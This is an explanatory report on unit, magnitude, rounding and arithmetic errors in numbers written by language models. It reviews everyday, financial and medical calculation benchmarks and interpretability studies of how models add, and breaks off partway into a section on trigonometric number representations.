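# Unit, magnitude and arithmetic errors in the numbers language models write

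## What is a numerical slip, and how does a model write a number?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write numbers the same way they write words, one small piece at a time. A numerical slip is an error in which a model has the right facts and method but uses the wrong unit, misplaces the decimal point or gets a digit of a sum wrong. These slips matter most when people act on a figure without recalculating it, as they may with a drug dose or a company's revenue.

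*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) includes an example of a numerical slip. Mistral Small 4, a model whose parameters anyone can download, was told that a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and was asked for the total length in metres. It correctly calculated that 11 × 330 = 3,630 centimetres, but gave its final answer as 3,630 metres instead of 36.3 metres. Its only error was leaving out the division by 100 that converts centimetres to metres.

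### Kinds of slip

A number is right or wrong only as part of a quantity, meaning a number together with its unit. For example, 3,630 can be correct in centimetres but absurd in metres. Automatic marking does not always check both. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) compares only the numbers when it checks the intermediate results of engineering solutions, so a solution with a wrong unit halfway through can pass that check.

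A unit error is a number attached to the wrong unit or used without a necessary conversion. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which classifies the mistakes models make in medical calculations, gives the example of a blood creatinine level of 134 micromoles per litre entered into a formula as 134 milligrams per decilitre. The correct value is about 1.5 milligrams per decilitre.

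A magnitude error is an answer wrong by an exact power of ten, such as 10 or 1,000. Shifting a decimal point or omitting "in millions" from the head of a table produces one. For questions about tables, *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2025) has a separate category of scale error, in which the model's code computes the expected number but the answer gives it on the wrong scale. An error can be both a unit error and a magnitude error. The board answer is both because it was caused by a unit mistake, and metric units differ from one another by powers of ten.

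In an arithmetic error, the inputs and the formula are correct but the result is wrong, as when a model adds 147 and 255 and writes 302 instead of 402. Rounding errors are harder to identify because they depend on the tolerance, which is how far an answer may be from the reference value and still count as correct. The medical benchmark that Wang and colleagues started from accepted any answer within 5%. They replaced this with a margin based on the number of decimal places in the answer, 0.05 for one and 0.005 for two. If the true value is 10.72, an answer of 10.6 is correct under the 5% rule but wrong under the new one.

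Some sign errors are obvious from the answer. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) reports that when a model subtracts a larger number from a smaller one, it often gets the size right but drops the minus sign. A sign error in the middle of a calculation is harder to detect from the final answer. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) asked the model Qwen-2.5-72B for the determinant of a four-by-four grid of numbers, a single value found by adding and subtracting many products. The model got every product and sum right, but at one position it wrote a minus where the rule requires a plus, so it answered 323 instead of 83.

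The remaining kind of error is in copying or extraction, where the model takes the wrong number from its source or reproduces the right one wrongly. Wang and colleagues mention a model that picks yesterday's creatinine value out of a patient's notes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) let Gemini 2.5 Pro use a short computer program to add long numbers. In some of the errors that remained, the model had failed to copy the program's answer correctly.

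These categories are hard to apply consistently, so any count of slips by type is uncertain. Wang and colleagues classify misreading micromoles per litre as milligrams per decilitre as wrong extraction in one example and, with the figure of 134, as a unit error in another. On a sample of 46 questions, medical experts and non-experts agreed 95.7% of the time about arithmetic errors but only 76.1% of the time about extraction errors. The language model used for automatic sorting agreed with the experts about three-quarters of the time on each type.

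Some apparent slips are marking errors. Atta-Duncan's marking program could not read scientific notation with a multiplication sign, such as 1.494 × 10⁴. It gave the model GPT-OSS-20B a score of 1.7% on 1,000 problems that used scientific notation. The score rose to 98.8% after a fixed rule rewrote the answers in a form the program could read.

### Slips and false facts

A factual error is a false statement about the world that no calculation from the given information would correct. For example, a model might say that the Moon is 250,000 kilometres away. The average distance is about 384,000 kilometres, which can't be worked out from the question, so the model needs a better source. If the question had included the distance and the model had repeated it wrongly, the same answer would be a copying error, and rereading the question would be enough to correct it.

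The size of an error does not show whether it is a numerical slip or a factual error. A model that gives the Moon's distance as 38,400 kilometres is wrong by a factor of about ten, as it would be if it had misplaced a decimal point. Under this definition, it has made a factual error if it recalled the wrong number, and a slip if it recalled the right number but dropped a digit while writing it. The answer alone does not show which happened.

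A wrong conversion factor can be a false fact that produces a unit error. For example, a model that has learned that a mile is 1.8 kilometres converts 100 miles to 180 kilometres instead of 161, even though its multiplication is correct. Wang and colleagues count a wrong conversion factor as a unit error, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe the wrong quantity. For fixing the error, it is better to distinguish the false fact from the unit error, which can be done by adding the correct factor to the question and asking again. If the error disappears, the model lacked the fact, and if it remains, the model is failing to use a fact it was given.

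Using the wrong formula is also not a slip. A model may correctly calculate a patient's kidney function with a formula that does not suit the patient, and a calculator would give the same result. Wang and colleagues put this mistake in a separate category, along with formulas that the model has distorted or made up. The distinction matters in practice because slips account for a large share of errors. Gull and colleagues tested eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini, on engineering problems, and domain experts traced most of the wrong answers to calculation slips. Conceptual errors were more common on harder problems than on easy ones.

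### How a model writes a number

A model reads and writes text in tokens, the pieces it handles one step at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. *Benford's Curse* (2025) shows the two common ways with 2718281.828459045. Some models read it digit by digit, while others read it as 271, 828, 1, a decimal point, 828, 459 and 045.

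Qwen models and early versions of Llama give each digit its own token, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. Companies with closed models do not always publish how their models split numbers, but researchers can infer it from the companies' token counters. Bie and colleagues found that the count rises by one token for every three digits with Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, and by one for every digit with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

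Grouping by threes has an odd consequence. Llama 3.1 8B groups digits from the left, as *IGC* (2025) reports, so the place value of a token depends on how long the whole number is. In 123456 the token 123 stands for 123,000. In 1234567 the same token stands for 1,230,000. (Digit grouping is also one cause of wrong sums.)

How a number is split into tokens determines how much of it a model must predict at once. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) illustrates this with 347 + 231 = 578. A model that has 578 as one token must produce all three digits in a single pass through its network. A model with single-digit tokens makes three passes, writing 5, then 7 with the 5 already in its input, then 8. A blind guess would be right once in a thousand tries either way, but the first model chooses once from a thousand options, while the second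 chooses three times from ten.

Children learn to add from right to left, because each column may carry to the column on its left, but models write numbers from left to right. This order causes no trouble in 347 + 231, where no column carries, but it does in 147 + 255. The last column gives 7 + 5 = 12 and carries 1, the middle column gives 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 and carries 1, and the first column gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. To write the 4, a model must already have accounted for digits that it will write up to two steps later. Using three-digit tokens only moves the difficulty to carries between groups of digits. In 147,600 + 255,400, the first token of the answer is 403 rather than 402 because the second group carries 1.

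Researchers can test how far models look ahead by using probes, small classifiers trained to read information out of a model's internal activations. In *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann probed Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small models with single-digit tokens, just before each wrote the first digit of a three-digit sum. The probes could read that first digit with high accuracy, but they identified the last digit less than 24% of the time, where guessing would give about 10%. The two models seem to start writing the answer with little information about its last digit.

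A later experiment by the same three researchers suggests that this depends on what the task demands. They trained very small models on three-digit addition, some with all numbers written backwards, so that the units came first and no digit depended on a later one. Models that wrote backwards one digit at a time held almost no information about the digits still to come. With numbers in the normal order, probes could read the second digit in 29% of cases in one version of the model and in 69% in another. So models work ahead when the current digit requires it, but only partly. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists writing numbers backwards among the remedies for weak arithmetic.

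A model can also get around the difficulty with a chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its final answer. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) illustrates this with 3 + (2 − 1) × 5. Without a chain of thought, a model must produce 8 at once, but with one it can write 3 + 1 × 5, then 3 + 5, then 8, and can read each line it has written. For a long sum, it can go through the columns from right to left, note each carry, and copy out the total at the end.

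Ni, who compares the written steps to an external working memory, measured their effect on Gemini 3's accuracy across a broad set of elementary number tasks. On numbers longer than the usual range, the model was exactly right in 63.4% of cases with minimal thinking and 85.0% with high thinking, which used about 21 times as many tokens per request. But on numbers of ordinary length, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.4%. Ni suggests that extra reasoning can introduce new errors where a model already does well. This is plausible because each intermediate result is another number to write and copy. The error in the board problem arose this way, between a correct intermediate line and the final one.

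### Measuring the size of a slip

It helps to have one measure for errors as different as a lost "in millions" and a wrong last digit. The log error is the base-10 logarithm of the stated value divided by the true value, with both in the same unit:

log error = log₁₀(stated value ÷ true value)

A correct answer has a log error of 0, an answer ten times too large has a log error of 1, and an answer ten times too small has a log error of −1. Percentage error lacks this symmetry, since the answer that is too large is off by 900% and the one that is too small by 90%. The answer for the boards is 100 times too large (3,630 ÷ 36.3), so its log error is 2.

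| Slip | Stated value | True value | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In millions" lost | $4.2 | $4.2 million | −6 |
| Centimetres labelled as metres | 3,630 m | 36.3 m | 2 |
| Pounds taken for kilograms | 154 kg | 70 kg | 0.34 |
| Miles taken for kilometres | 100 km | 161 km | −0.21 |
| Missed carry in the first digit | 302 | 402 | −0.12 |
| Wrong last digit | 403 | 402 | 0.001 |
| Rounding | 36 m | 36.3 m | −0.004 |

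If an error is measured as the base-10 logarithm of the written number divided by the correct one, a shifted decimal point always gives a whole number. Confusing two particular units always gives the same value, about 0.34 for pounds and kilograms and about 0.21 for miles and kilometres, positive or negative depending on the direction. Rounding gives values close to zero. Arithmetic errors have no characteristic value, because a wrong digit matters more the further left it is. Many wrong answers from the same model can therefore be used to infer a good deal about what went wrong, even without the working. For example, many values near 0.34 suggest that the model is confusing pounds and kilograms.

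The log error does not always identify the cause of a slip. A whole number can result from either a misplaced decimal point or a confusion of metres and centimetres. Some other unit errors happen to give values close to a whole number. Mistaking square feet for square metres gives 1.03, and the creatinine mistake gives 1.95, so a program that rounded log errors to the nearest whole number would classify both as decimal shifts. Giving a determinant as 323 instead of 83 produces a log error of 0.59, which does not suggest any particular cause.

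Log error depends on the ratio of the written value to the true value, so it fails on scales where ratios are not meaningful, such as Celsius and Fahrenheit, whose zero points differ. Body temperature is 37 °C or 98.6 °F, and a model that writes 98.6 °C has a log error of 0.43. If it makes the same mistake with the boiling point of water, writing 212 °C instead of 100 °C, the log error is 0.33. At −40 degrees the two scales agree, so the error is zero, and at the freezing point of water, where the true value is 0 °C, the formula divides by zero. Converting the temperatures to kelvins first makes the ratio meaningful, but the log error for a body temperature of 98.6 °C is then only 0.08, which looks harmless.

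Log error also fails when the sign is wrong. If the truth is a profit of 83 and the model reports a loss of 83, the ratio is −1, which has no real logarithm. Ignoring the signs would give a log error of zero, the same as for a correct answer. Log error is undefined when the true value is zero, whatever the unit, and it can make small errors look large when the true value is close to zero. If a company made a profit of $1 and a summary reports $1,000, the log error is 3, as large as that of a thousandfold overdose. Scores built on log error need separate rules for all of these cases.

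## How often do models misstate quantities in realistic tasks?

Calculation errors make up between a sixth and two-thirds of the mistakes models make in tests of everyday, financial and medical calculation, and unit errors make up less than a tenth. The tests mostly used models from 2025 or earlier. The range is wide partly because the models and tasks differ, and partly because researchers grade answers and classify mistakes differently.

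### Everyday calculations

*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbots in October 2025 on 500 practical questions, such as how much $50,000 will grow to in 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly. The answer key for each question is the output of a matching calculator from Omni Calculator, a company that publishes calculators online. The researchers used the free versions of the chatbots through their public interfaces and do not report whether the chatbots could run code.

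Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. Rounding accounted for 34.7% of the errors, calculation for 33.4%, wrong formulas for 13.4%, wrong assumptions for 11.8% and misused inputs for 4.7%. The five chatbots were wrong 45.5% of the time on average, so rounding errors and calculation errors each affected about 15% of all answers.

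The share of rounding errors depends heavily on the marking rule. An answer counted as correct only if it matched every digit on the calculator's display. For the deposit question, the correct answer is $53,892.27. ChatGPT-5 answered $53,908.65, Claude $53,906.50 and DeepSeek $53,890.45. All three counted as wrong, although the largest error is 0.03%. Herambourg and colleagues classified the first two as calculation errors and the third as a rounding error, so both categories include tiny differences.

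If every rounding error had counted as correct, average accuracy would have risen from about 54% to 70%. Allowing a margin of even 0.1% would also remove some calculation errors, but it is unclear how many because the published counts group errors by kind, not size. Other answers would be wrong under any sensible rule, such as when ChatGPT-5 put the odds of matching five of six lottery balls at 1 in 401,397 instead of 1 in 520,521.

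Allowing a margin of error can also hide real mistakes. Gemini was asked for the remainder of 987,654,321 divided by 12,345,689, and wrote 12,334,890 instead of 12,344,890. It got one digit of the subtraction wrong, but the result is off by less than 0.1%.

In at least one published example, an apparent arithmetic error is actually a difference in assumptions. The question asks how much a 35-year-old with $40,000 will have at age 67 after saving $500 a month at 7% a year, compounded annually. The answer key gives $1,009,919.76, and Grok 4 answered $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues point to a power that Grok miscalculated, but that mistake changes the result by only about $48, while the two answers differ by more than $46,000. The difference comes from when the deposits are made. The key is calculated with $6,000 deposited at the end of each year, and depositing it at the start of each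 year gives Grok's answer to the cent. Neither schedule matches the monthly deposits described in the question.

Unit errors made up 0.0% of the total, but the chatbots may still have confused units. Before marking, the researchers converted every answer to the calculator's own unit, so a correct quantity in another unit counted as correct. That is reasonable, but they also give the use of a gas constant without converting the temperature to kelvins as an example of a wrong assumption, and this report counts that as a unit error.

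Omni Calculator has an interest in the result, because people who distrust chatbots' arithmetic may use its calculators instead. The company's *The ORCA Benchmark Evaluates How Well AIs Deal with Everyday Math* lists all seven authors as the benchmark's team and advises readers to check every number a chatbot gives them. Anyone can recompute the answer keys, so this interest is no reason to dismiss them. But two of the design choices, exact matching and leaving out the most trivial questions, lower the scores. Omni Calculator tells readers that they have a 40% chance of a wrong answer when they ask AI for everyday maths, which does not follow from a test without the easiest questions.

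The two accounts also differ on procedure. According to the company's report, only a chatbot's first answer counted, while the paper describes asking once more when an answer had too few decimals. The scores are for the free chatbots available in October 2025 and should not be applied to models released in 2026.

### Financial calculations

Finance tests often allow a margin of error. In *FINCHAIN* (2025), Xie, Orel and colleagues generated 2,900 problems from templates, short programs that fill in names and amounts and calculate the right answer. They accepted any answer within 5%, a threshold taken from auditing, where smaller deviations are generally considered immaterial. Grok's answer to the retirement question, 4.6% above the answer key, would have passed. When models were prompted to write out their steps, GPT-5 gave the right final answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 83% and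 GPT-4.1 85%.

The researchers also read six models' answers to 200 of the questions and gave each answer one label. The last four models in the table are small, with about seven billion parameters each.

| Model | No error | Calculation | Concept | Unit or precision | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 80.5% | 7.5% | 9.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.5% | 18.0% | 8.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
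| Fin-R1 | 39.0% | 35.5% | 18.0% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 34.0% | 44.0% | 17.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Mathstral | 23.5% | 36.0% | 30.5% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Finance-Qwen | 10.0% | 24.5% | 31.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The remaining answers were unreadable or contained invented information. Finance-Qwen had by far the most of these, at 32.5%.

Unit or precision errors affected between 1.5% and 6% of answers. The category covers wrong units, wrong scale (such as dollars for millions of dollars) and unjustified rounding, so unit errors alone are at most this common and probably rarer. The error counts are also small, with GPT-5-mini making three such errors in 200 answers, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 4%. The problems gave models little opportunity to confuse units, because Xie and colleagues had standardised the units in every template, whereas units in company accounts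 are less consistent.

Some of the labels are doubtful. The researchers' example of a calculation error is GPT-5-mini's multiplication of 3,592,610.3 by 1.8632, which gave 6,693,751.51. That product is correct, but the reference total is about $6.68 million, so the difference must come from an earlier step. Their example of a precision error is a rebate of $355.25, which the model reached by rounding 175.5 credits down to 175. Without rounding, the rebate is $356.27. Both answers are well within 5% of the reference, so the labellers seem to have used a stricter standard than the automatic marking.

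Calculation mistakes remain a large category of error when answers must be within 0.2% of the correct value. *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen models from early 2025 or before on 2,238 problems. The models either reasoned in words or wrote a program, which a computer then ran. On the 238 hardest problems, GPT-4o answered 65.6% correctly when it reasoned in words and 83.6% when it wrote programs. OpenAI's o1 did best, with 81.1% and 89.1%.

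The researchers then examined 80 wrong answers that DeepSeek-R1 had produced with programs. They attributed 32 to calculation errors, 21 to a wrong formula, 20 to a misunderstanding of the problem and 7 to taking a wrong number from the text or table. Calculation errors include mistakes in unit conversions, percentage formats, rounding and signs, which occur when the model writes those steps incorrectly in the program. Combined with DeepSeek-R1's error rates, these shares imply that roughly 4 to 6% of all its answers contained a calculation error, with little difference between easy and hard problems.

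Tang and colleagues also corrected 95 of the 1,330 answers (about 7%) in the answer keys of four older financial datasets, and reworded 113 ambiguous questions. On the largest dataset, CodeFinQA, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 87.4%, even though the new marking was stricter. The researchers had changed only 14% of the questions, so the corrections alone do not explain the 26.5-point rise. Part of it may come from specifying the unit, percentage format, sign and number of decimals for each answer. If a question doesn't specify the format, a model that answers 12.5 (meaning percent) is marked wrong when the key is 0.125, even though the two values are equal.

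These problems supply all the necessary figures, usually in a short text or table. With real company reports, much of the work is finding the right figure. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 7,500 questions about reports filed by 43 companies with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Even when given the relevant passages, GPT-5 with web search was fully correct only about 43% of the time, whether the question concerned one passage, several companies or several years. Human experts scored between 83% and 92%.

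These scores reflect omissions as well as slips. Three language models judged the answers, and an answer that left out a key point did not count as correct even if every number in it was right. One published failure shows a kind of slip that short problems rarely test. A model found both percentages it needed from a company's revenue figures, 70% and 65%, but assigned each to the wrong year. A program that only checked whether the numbers appeared in the filings would miss this error. Figures or facts from the wrong period accounted for about 5% of errors on questions that followed one company over several years. This may be an overestimate, because a type of error counted if any one of the three judges named it.

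The same test shows that a model can make few numerical errors and still be unreliable. On questions about several companies or years, models trained for finance made fewer numerical errors than general-purpose open-weight models but made up more information. One finance model, Fin-R1, had the highest score on questions about single passages, at 57%, but answered only 3% correctly when it had to compare companies.

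### Medical calculations

The main test of medical calculation, MedCalc-Bench, has 1,048 questions based on 55 calculators from MDCalc, a website that clinicians use. A model reads a patient's notes, chooses a formula, finds the values and calculates a result. The original marking covered only the final answer and allowed a 5% margin. Because a model could pass with the wrong method, Wang and colleagues published a stricter version in September 2025.

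One of their examples concerns sodium in the blood. High blood sugar lowers the measured sodium level, so doctors correct for it. The required formula adds 0.024 × (glucose − 100) to the measured value. With a sodium level of 127 and a glucose level of 527, this gives 127 + 0.024 × 427 = 137.2. The model instead calculated 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4, using the wrong coefficient and not subtracting 100 from the glucose level. Its answer passed because the accepted range was 130.4 to 144.1.

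The margin was 5% of the whole sodium level, most of which the model had copied from the notes. The model only had to calculate the correction, which was 10.2, and a correction as low as 3.4 would have passed. A percentage margin can be much looser than it looks when the calculation makes a small change to a large number.

The new method grades four steps:

1. **Formula:** A language model acting as judge compares the chosen formula with a reference formula.
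2. **Values:** The judge checks the numbers and other facts taken from the notes against the correct ones.
3. **Calculation:** The judge checks only the arithmetic, without seeing the right answer.
4. **Final answer:** The judge compares the result with the key, allowing for valid unit conversions.

An answer is correct only if it passes all four steps. For each wrong answer, Wang and colleagues also record the first step that failed. This shows where to begin fixing a model, but it undercounts arithmetic errors, because if a model picks the wrong formula and then multiplies wrongly, only the formula error is recorded.

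GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6% under the new method, in which the researchers removed 108 faulty questions, graded the steps and narrowed the margin for the final answer. The sodium answer would fail the narrower margin even if nobody checked the formula. However, the researchers also told the judge to accept answers rounded to the nearest whole number, which is more lenient than the rule in the paper. The results do not show how much of the fall came from each change, so the 19-point drop can't be read as the share of answers that were right by luck.

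Some of the faulty questions contained the same kinds of error the test was meant to find. For one calculator, which corrects a time interval in the heartbeat, the question asked for seconds but the answer key was in milliseconds, so a correct answer looked wrong by a factor of 1,000. In another 45 cases the answer was negative and the benchmark had the upper and lower limits of the accepted range swapped, so no answer could pass.

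Wang and colleagues sorted errors into eight categories: formula, extraction, unit conversion, arithmetic, rounding, missing values, misread clinical findings, and missing adjustments for factors such as sex. One answer could belong to several categories. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, wrote out its steps, its answers to 940 questions received 2,460 error labels, including 757 for formulas, 426 for arithmetic, 204 for unit conversion and 11 for rounding.

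Giving Llama a worked example from the same calculator reduced formula errors to 295 and unit errors to 82, but arithmetic errors rose slightly, to 455. An example can show the model that a formula needs creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, but not how to multiply a new patient's numbers. Many of the unit errors therefore seem to have occurred because the model didn't know or didn't notice which conversion the formula required. Llama got fewer than one in ten questions right without the example, so its error counts are a poor guide to how often stronger models make these mistakes.

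### Comparing the fields

The table gives each type of slip as a share of wrong answers, except for Wang and colleagues' figures, which are shares of all error labels.

| Study | Model | Margin | Calculation | Unit | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herambourg and colleagues | Five chatbots | None (displayed digits) | 33% | 0% | 35% |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 5% | 38% | 8%, with rounding | Counted under unit |
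| Xie and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | 5% | 61% | 5%, with rounding | Counted under unit |
| Tang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, with programs | 0.2% | 40%, all slips except extraction | Counted under calculation | Counted under calculation |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | By decimal places | 17% | 8% | 0.4% |

Calculation errors are more common than unit errors in the three studies that separate the two. This is true of all six models that Xie and colleagues examined, and of Llama when it worked without code. This ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages because it holds despite large differences in marking.

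Averaging the percentages would be misleading because the studies count rounding errors differently. Rounding makes up 35% of errors in the study of interest calculations, which counted any small difference from the displayed digits. It makes up 0.4% in the study of drug doses, which used the label only when rounding alone put an answer outside the margin. Llama also made so many other errors that rounding could only be a small part of the total. The percentages therefore do not mean that chatbots are 90 times more likely to round badly when they calculate interest than when they calculate a drug dose.

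Models with the same share of unit errors among their wrong answers can also make them at very different rates. In the financial test, unit or precision errors are about 8% of the wrong answers of both GPT-5-mini and Mathstral. But Mathstral was wrong almost four times as often, so 6% of its answers had such an error, compared with 1.5% of GPT-5-mini's. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs the rate per answer, though the share may matter more to someone trying to improve it.

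Error rates also depend on the mix of tasks. In the everyday test, the five chatbots answered 60% to 83% of questions correctly in mathematics and conversions, but 27% to 44% in physics. More physics questions would have lowered the scores and probably changed the mix of errors. Models also had more chances to make unit errors in the medical test than in the financial one, because medical notes may report a laboratory value in a unit that the formula does not accept, while the financial templates kept units consistent.

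A wider margin changes the number of errors much more than it changes how the answers rank. Xie and colleagues scored 100 answers with eight different margins and compared the scores with experts' ratings of the reasoning. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking, agreement was lowest with no margin (0.54), highest with a 5% margin (0.64), and still 0.59 with a 75% margin. Tests with different margins may therefore rank answers similarly even when their error counts differ widely.

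The result also depends on the judge, even when the definitions are the same. Wang and colleagues used three judges to assess a system on a medical test, where it looked up the correct formula but calculated without code. With a DeepSeek model as judge, calculation was the first failed step in 31.9% of wrong answers, compared with 17.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.0% for GPT-4.1. This more than fourfold difference is about as large as the gaps between fields in the table.

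## Why do models get sums and products wrong?

Models get sums and products wrong in different ways. When a model adds two long numbers without a calculator and makes a mistake, it has usually either lined the numbers up wrongly (misalignment) or got a carry wrong next to a column that adds up to 9 or 10. In a test that Bie and colleagues at Google published in February 2026, these two errors accounted for 92.4% of mistakes by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. Experiments on the internal activations of smaller models suggest that models estimate carries instead of working them out column by column.

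### The addition test

Bie and colleagues generated 100 additions at each length from 1 to 100 digits, each with two random numbers of that length. They used the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." None of the other prompts they tried gave clearly better accuracy.

Every model that worked without code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. But models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on slightly shorter ones, so length can't be the only difficulty.

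Bie and colleagues marked leniently. They ignored commas, and if a response contained several numbers, they marked the one closest to the correct sum, so a response that gave the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one still counted as correct. The mistakes are therefore mostly errors in addition rather than formatting.

| Model | Mistakes explained by misalignment or close carries | Digits per token | Most common shift |
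|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Up to 3 | Varies in direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

These percentages are shares of each model's mistakes, so they do not show which model was most accurate. Most of Claude's mistakes were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Some of the remaining mistakes were runaway answers, at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes thousands of digits long.

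### Misaligned numbers

The correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011. If a model shifts the first number one place to the left, it in effect adds 5555550 and 123456, and gets 5679006:

```
   555555         5555550
 + 123456       +  123456
 --------       ---------
   679011         5679006
```

The wrong answer is about 8.4 times too large, which is a log error of 0.92. Someone who saw only the size of the error could easily mistake it for a misplaced decimal point.

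Bie and colleagues could not observe how a model lined up the numbers, so they inferred the alignment from its answer. They shifted one of the numbers by 1 to 10 places, added the two, and checked whether the result began with the same six digits as the model's answer. In the example, any answer starting with 567900 would count as a misalignment. They compared only the first six digits because models tend to make further mistakes in later ones. A random wrong answer would be counted as a misalignment about 0.002% of the time.

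The check also counts an answer as a misalignment if it begins by copying one of the original numbers and then goes wrong, because a shift of six or more places usually gives a result with the same first six digits as one of those numbers. Bie and colleagues excluded complete copies. The problem matters little for the Gemini models and Gemma, which typically shifted a number by a single place.

The most common shift was one token. Models that split numbers into single-digit tokens were usually off by one place, and Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which use three digits per token, were most often off by three.

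Digit grouping also explains why GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits a six-digit number into two full tokens, but it splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rose and fell every three digits, while those of the models with single-digit tokens did not.

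The short token at the end therefore seems to make misalignment more likely, although the test does not show how. The model may get the length of one number wrong. Because the place value of that number's tokens depends on its length, the model would then line the two numbers up wrongly.

The models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so reading one digit at a time isn't necessarily better. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help. A 60-digit number takes 20 three-digit tokens or 60 single-digit tokens, so longer tokens leave fewer positions to confuse. But the models also differ in size, training and developer, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of token length.

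### Close carries

In 11 + 19, the units column gives 1 + 9 = 10, so the last digit is 0 and 1 carries to the tens. The tens column then gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the answer is 30. A model that drops the carry writes 20. A model can also carry when it shouldn't. In 10 + 19, the units add up to only 9, so a model that carries a 1 starts its answer with 3 instead of 2.

To find these errors, Bie and colleagues looked at the leftmost wrong digit in each wrong answer. They counted a close carry error if that digit was 1 too small and the column to its right added up to 10, or if it was 1 too large and that column added up to 9. The column total includes any carry from further right. For example, writing 302 instead of 402 for 147 + 255 is a close carry error because the tens column adds up to 4 + 5 + 1 = 10.

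This pattern is too common to be an accident. About 20% of columns are close carries, and a random wrong digit would have the required value one time in nine, so only about 2% of random mistakes would look like close carry errors.

Carry errors usually leave most of the answer's digits correct, while misaligning the digits can change almost all of them. A wrong digit halfway along a 60-digit sum changes the value by a negligible fraction, but the answer still counts as wrong.

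Bie and colleagues also asked whether close carry errors happen independently of each other. Suppose that a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, whatever happened at the others, and makes no other mistakes. If a sum has n close carries, the chance of a correct answer is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, for example, a 25-digit sum with 5 close carries comes out right 90% of the time, and a 75-digit sum with 15 close carries 74% of the time. Small risks add up, so a model can look reliable on short sums and still fail often on long ones. (The same formula appears in arguments about errors in long tasks.)

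To test the formula, the researchers used sums with exactly 15 close carries and excluded answers with other kinds of error. They chose p to match each model's overall error rate, which guaranteed a match on that rate, so they tested the formula on where the first error occurred. If errors are independent, a model gets i close carries right and then makes its first mistake with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ.

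The results were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. But several models were less likely to go wrong at the last close carry than the formula predicts, and models were generally more accurate on the final digits of a sum. The test also used only one value of n, so it does not show that p stays the same as numbers get longer.

### What happens inside the network

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from one token to another, and thousands of neurons respond to patterns in that information. To find out what a component does, researchers switch it off or replace its activations with those from a different sum, and see how the answer changes. This requires access to the model's internals, so the studies below all use open models, most of them small.

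*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that models do arithmetic by combining many rough rules, a "bag of heuristics". When Llama 3 8B calculates 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. No single rule identifies 158, but enough of them raise its score to make it the highest.

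About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still made the right answer more likely.

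So a model might get a problem wrong because too few rules apply to it, or because the rules that apply don't favour the right answer strongly enough. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong, which counts against the first explanation. The rules also gave the correct answer slightly less support in those problems, but a slight difference across 100 problems is weak evidence for the second.

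**Numbers on circles.** Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that models represent a number partly by its position on a line and partly by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On a circle that repeats every T, the number a has the coordinates:

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

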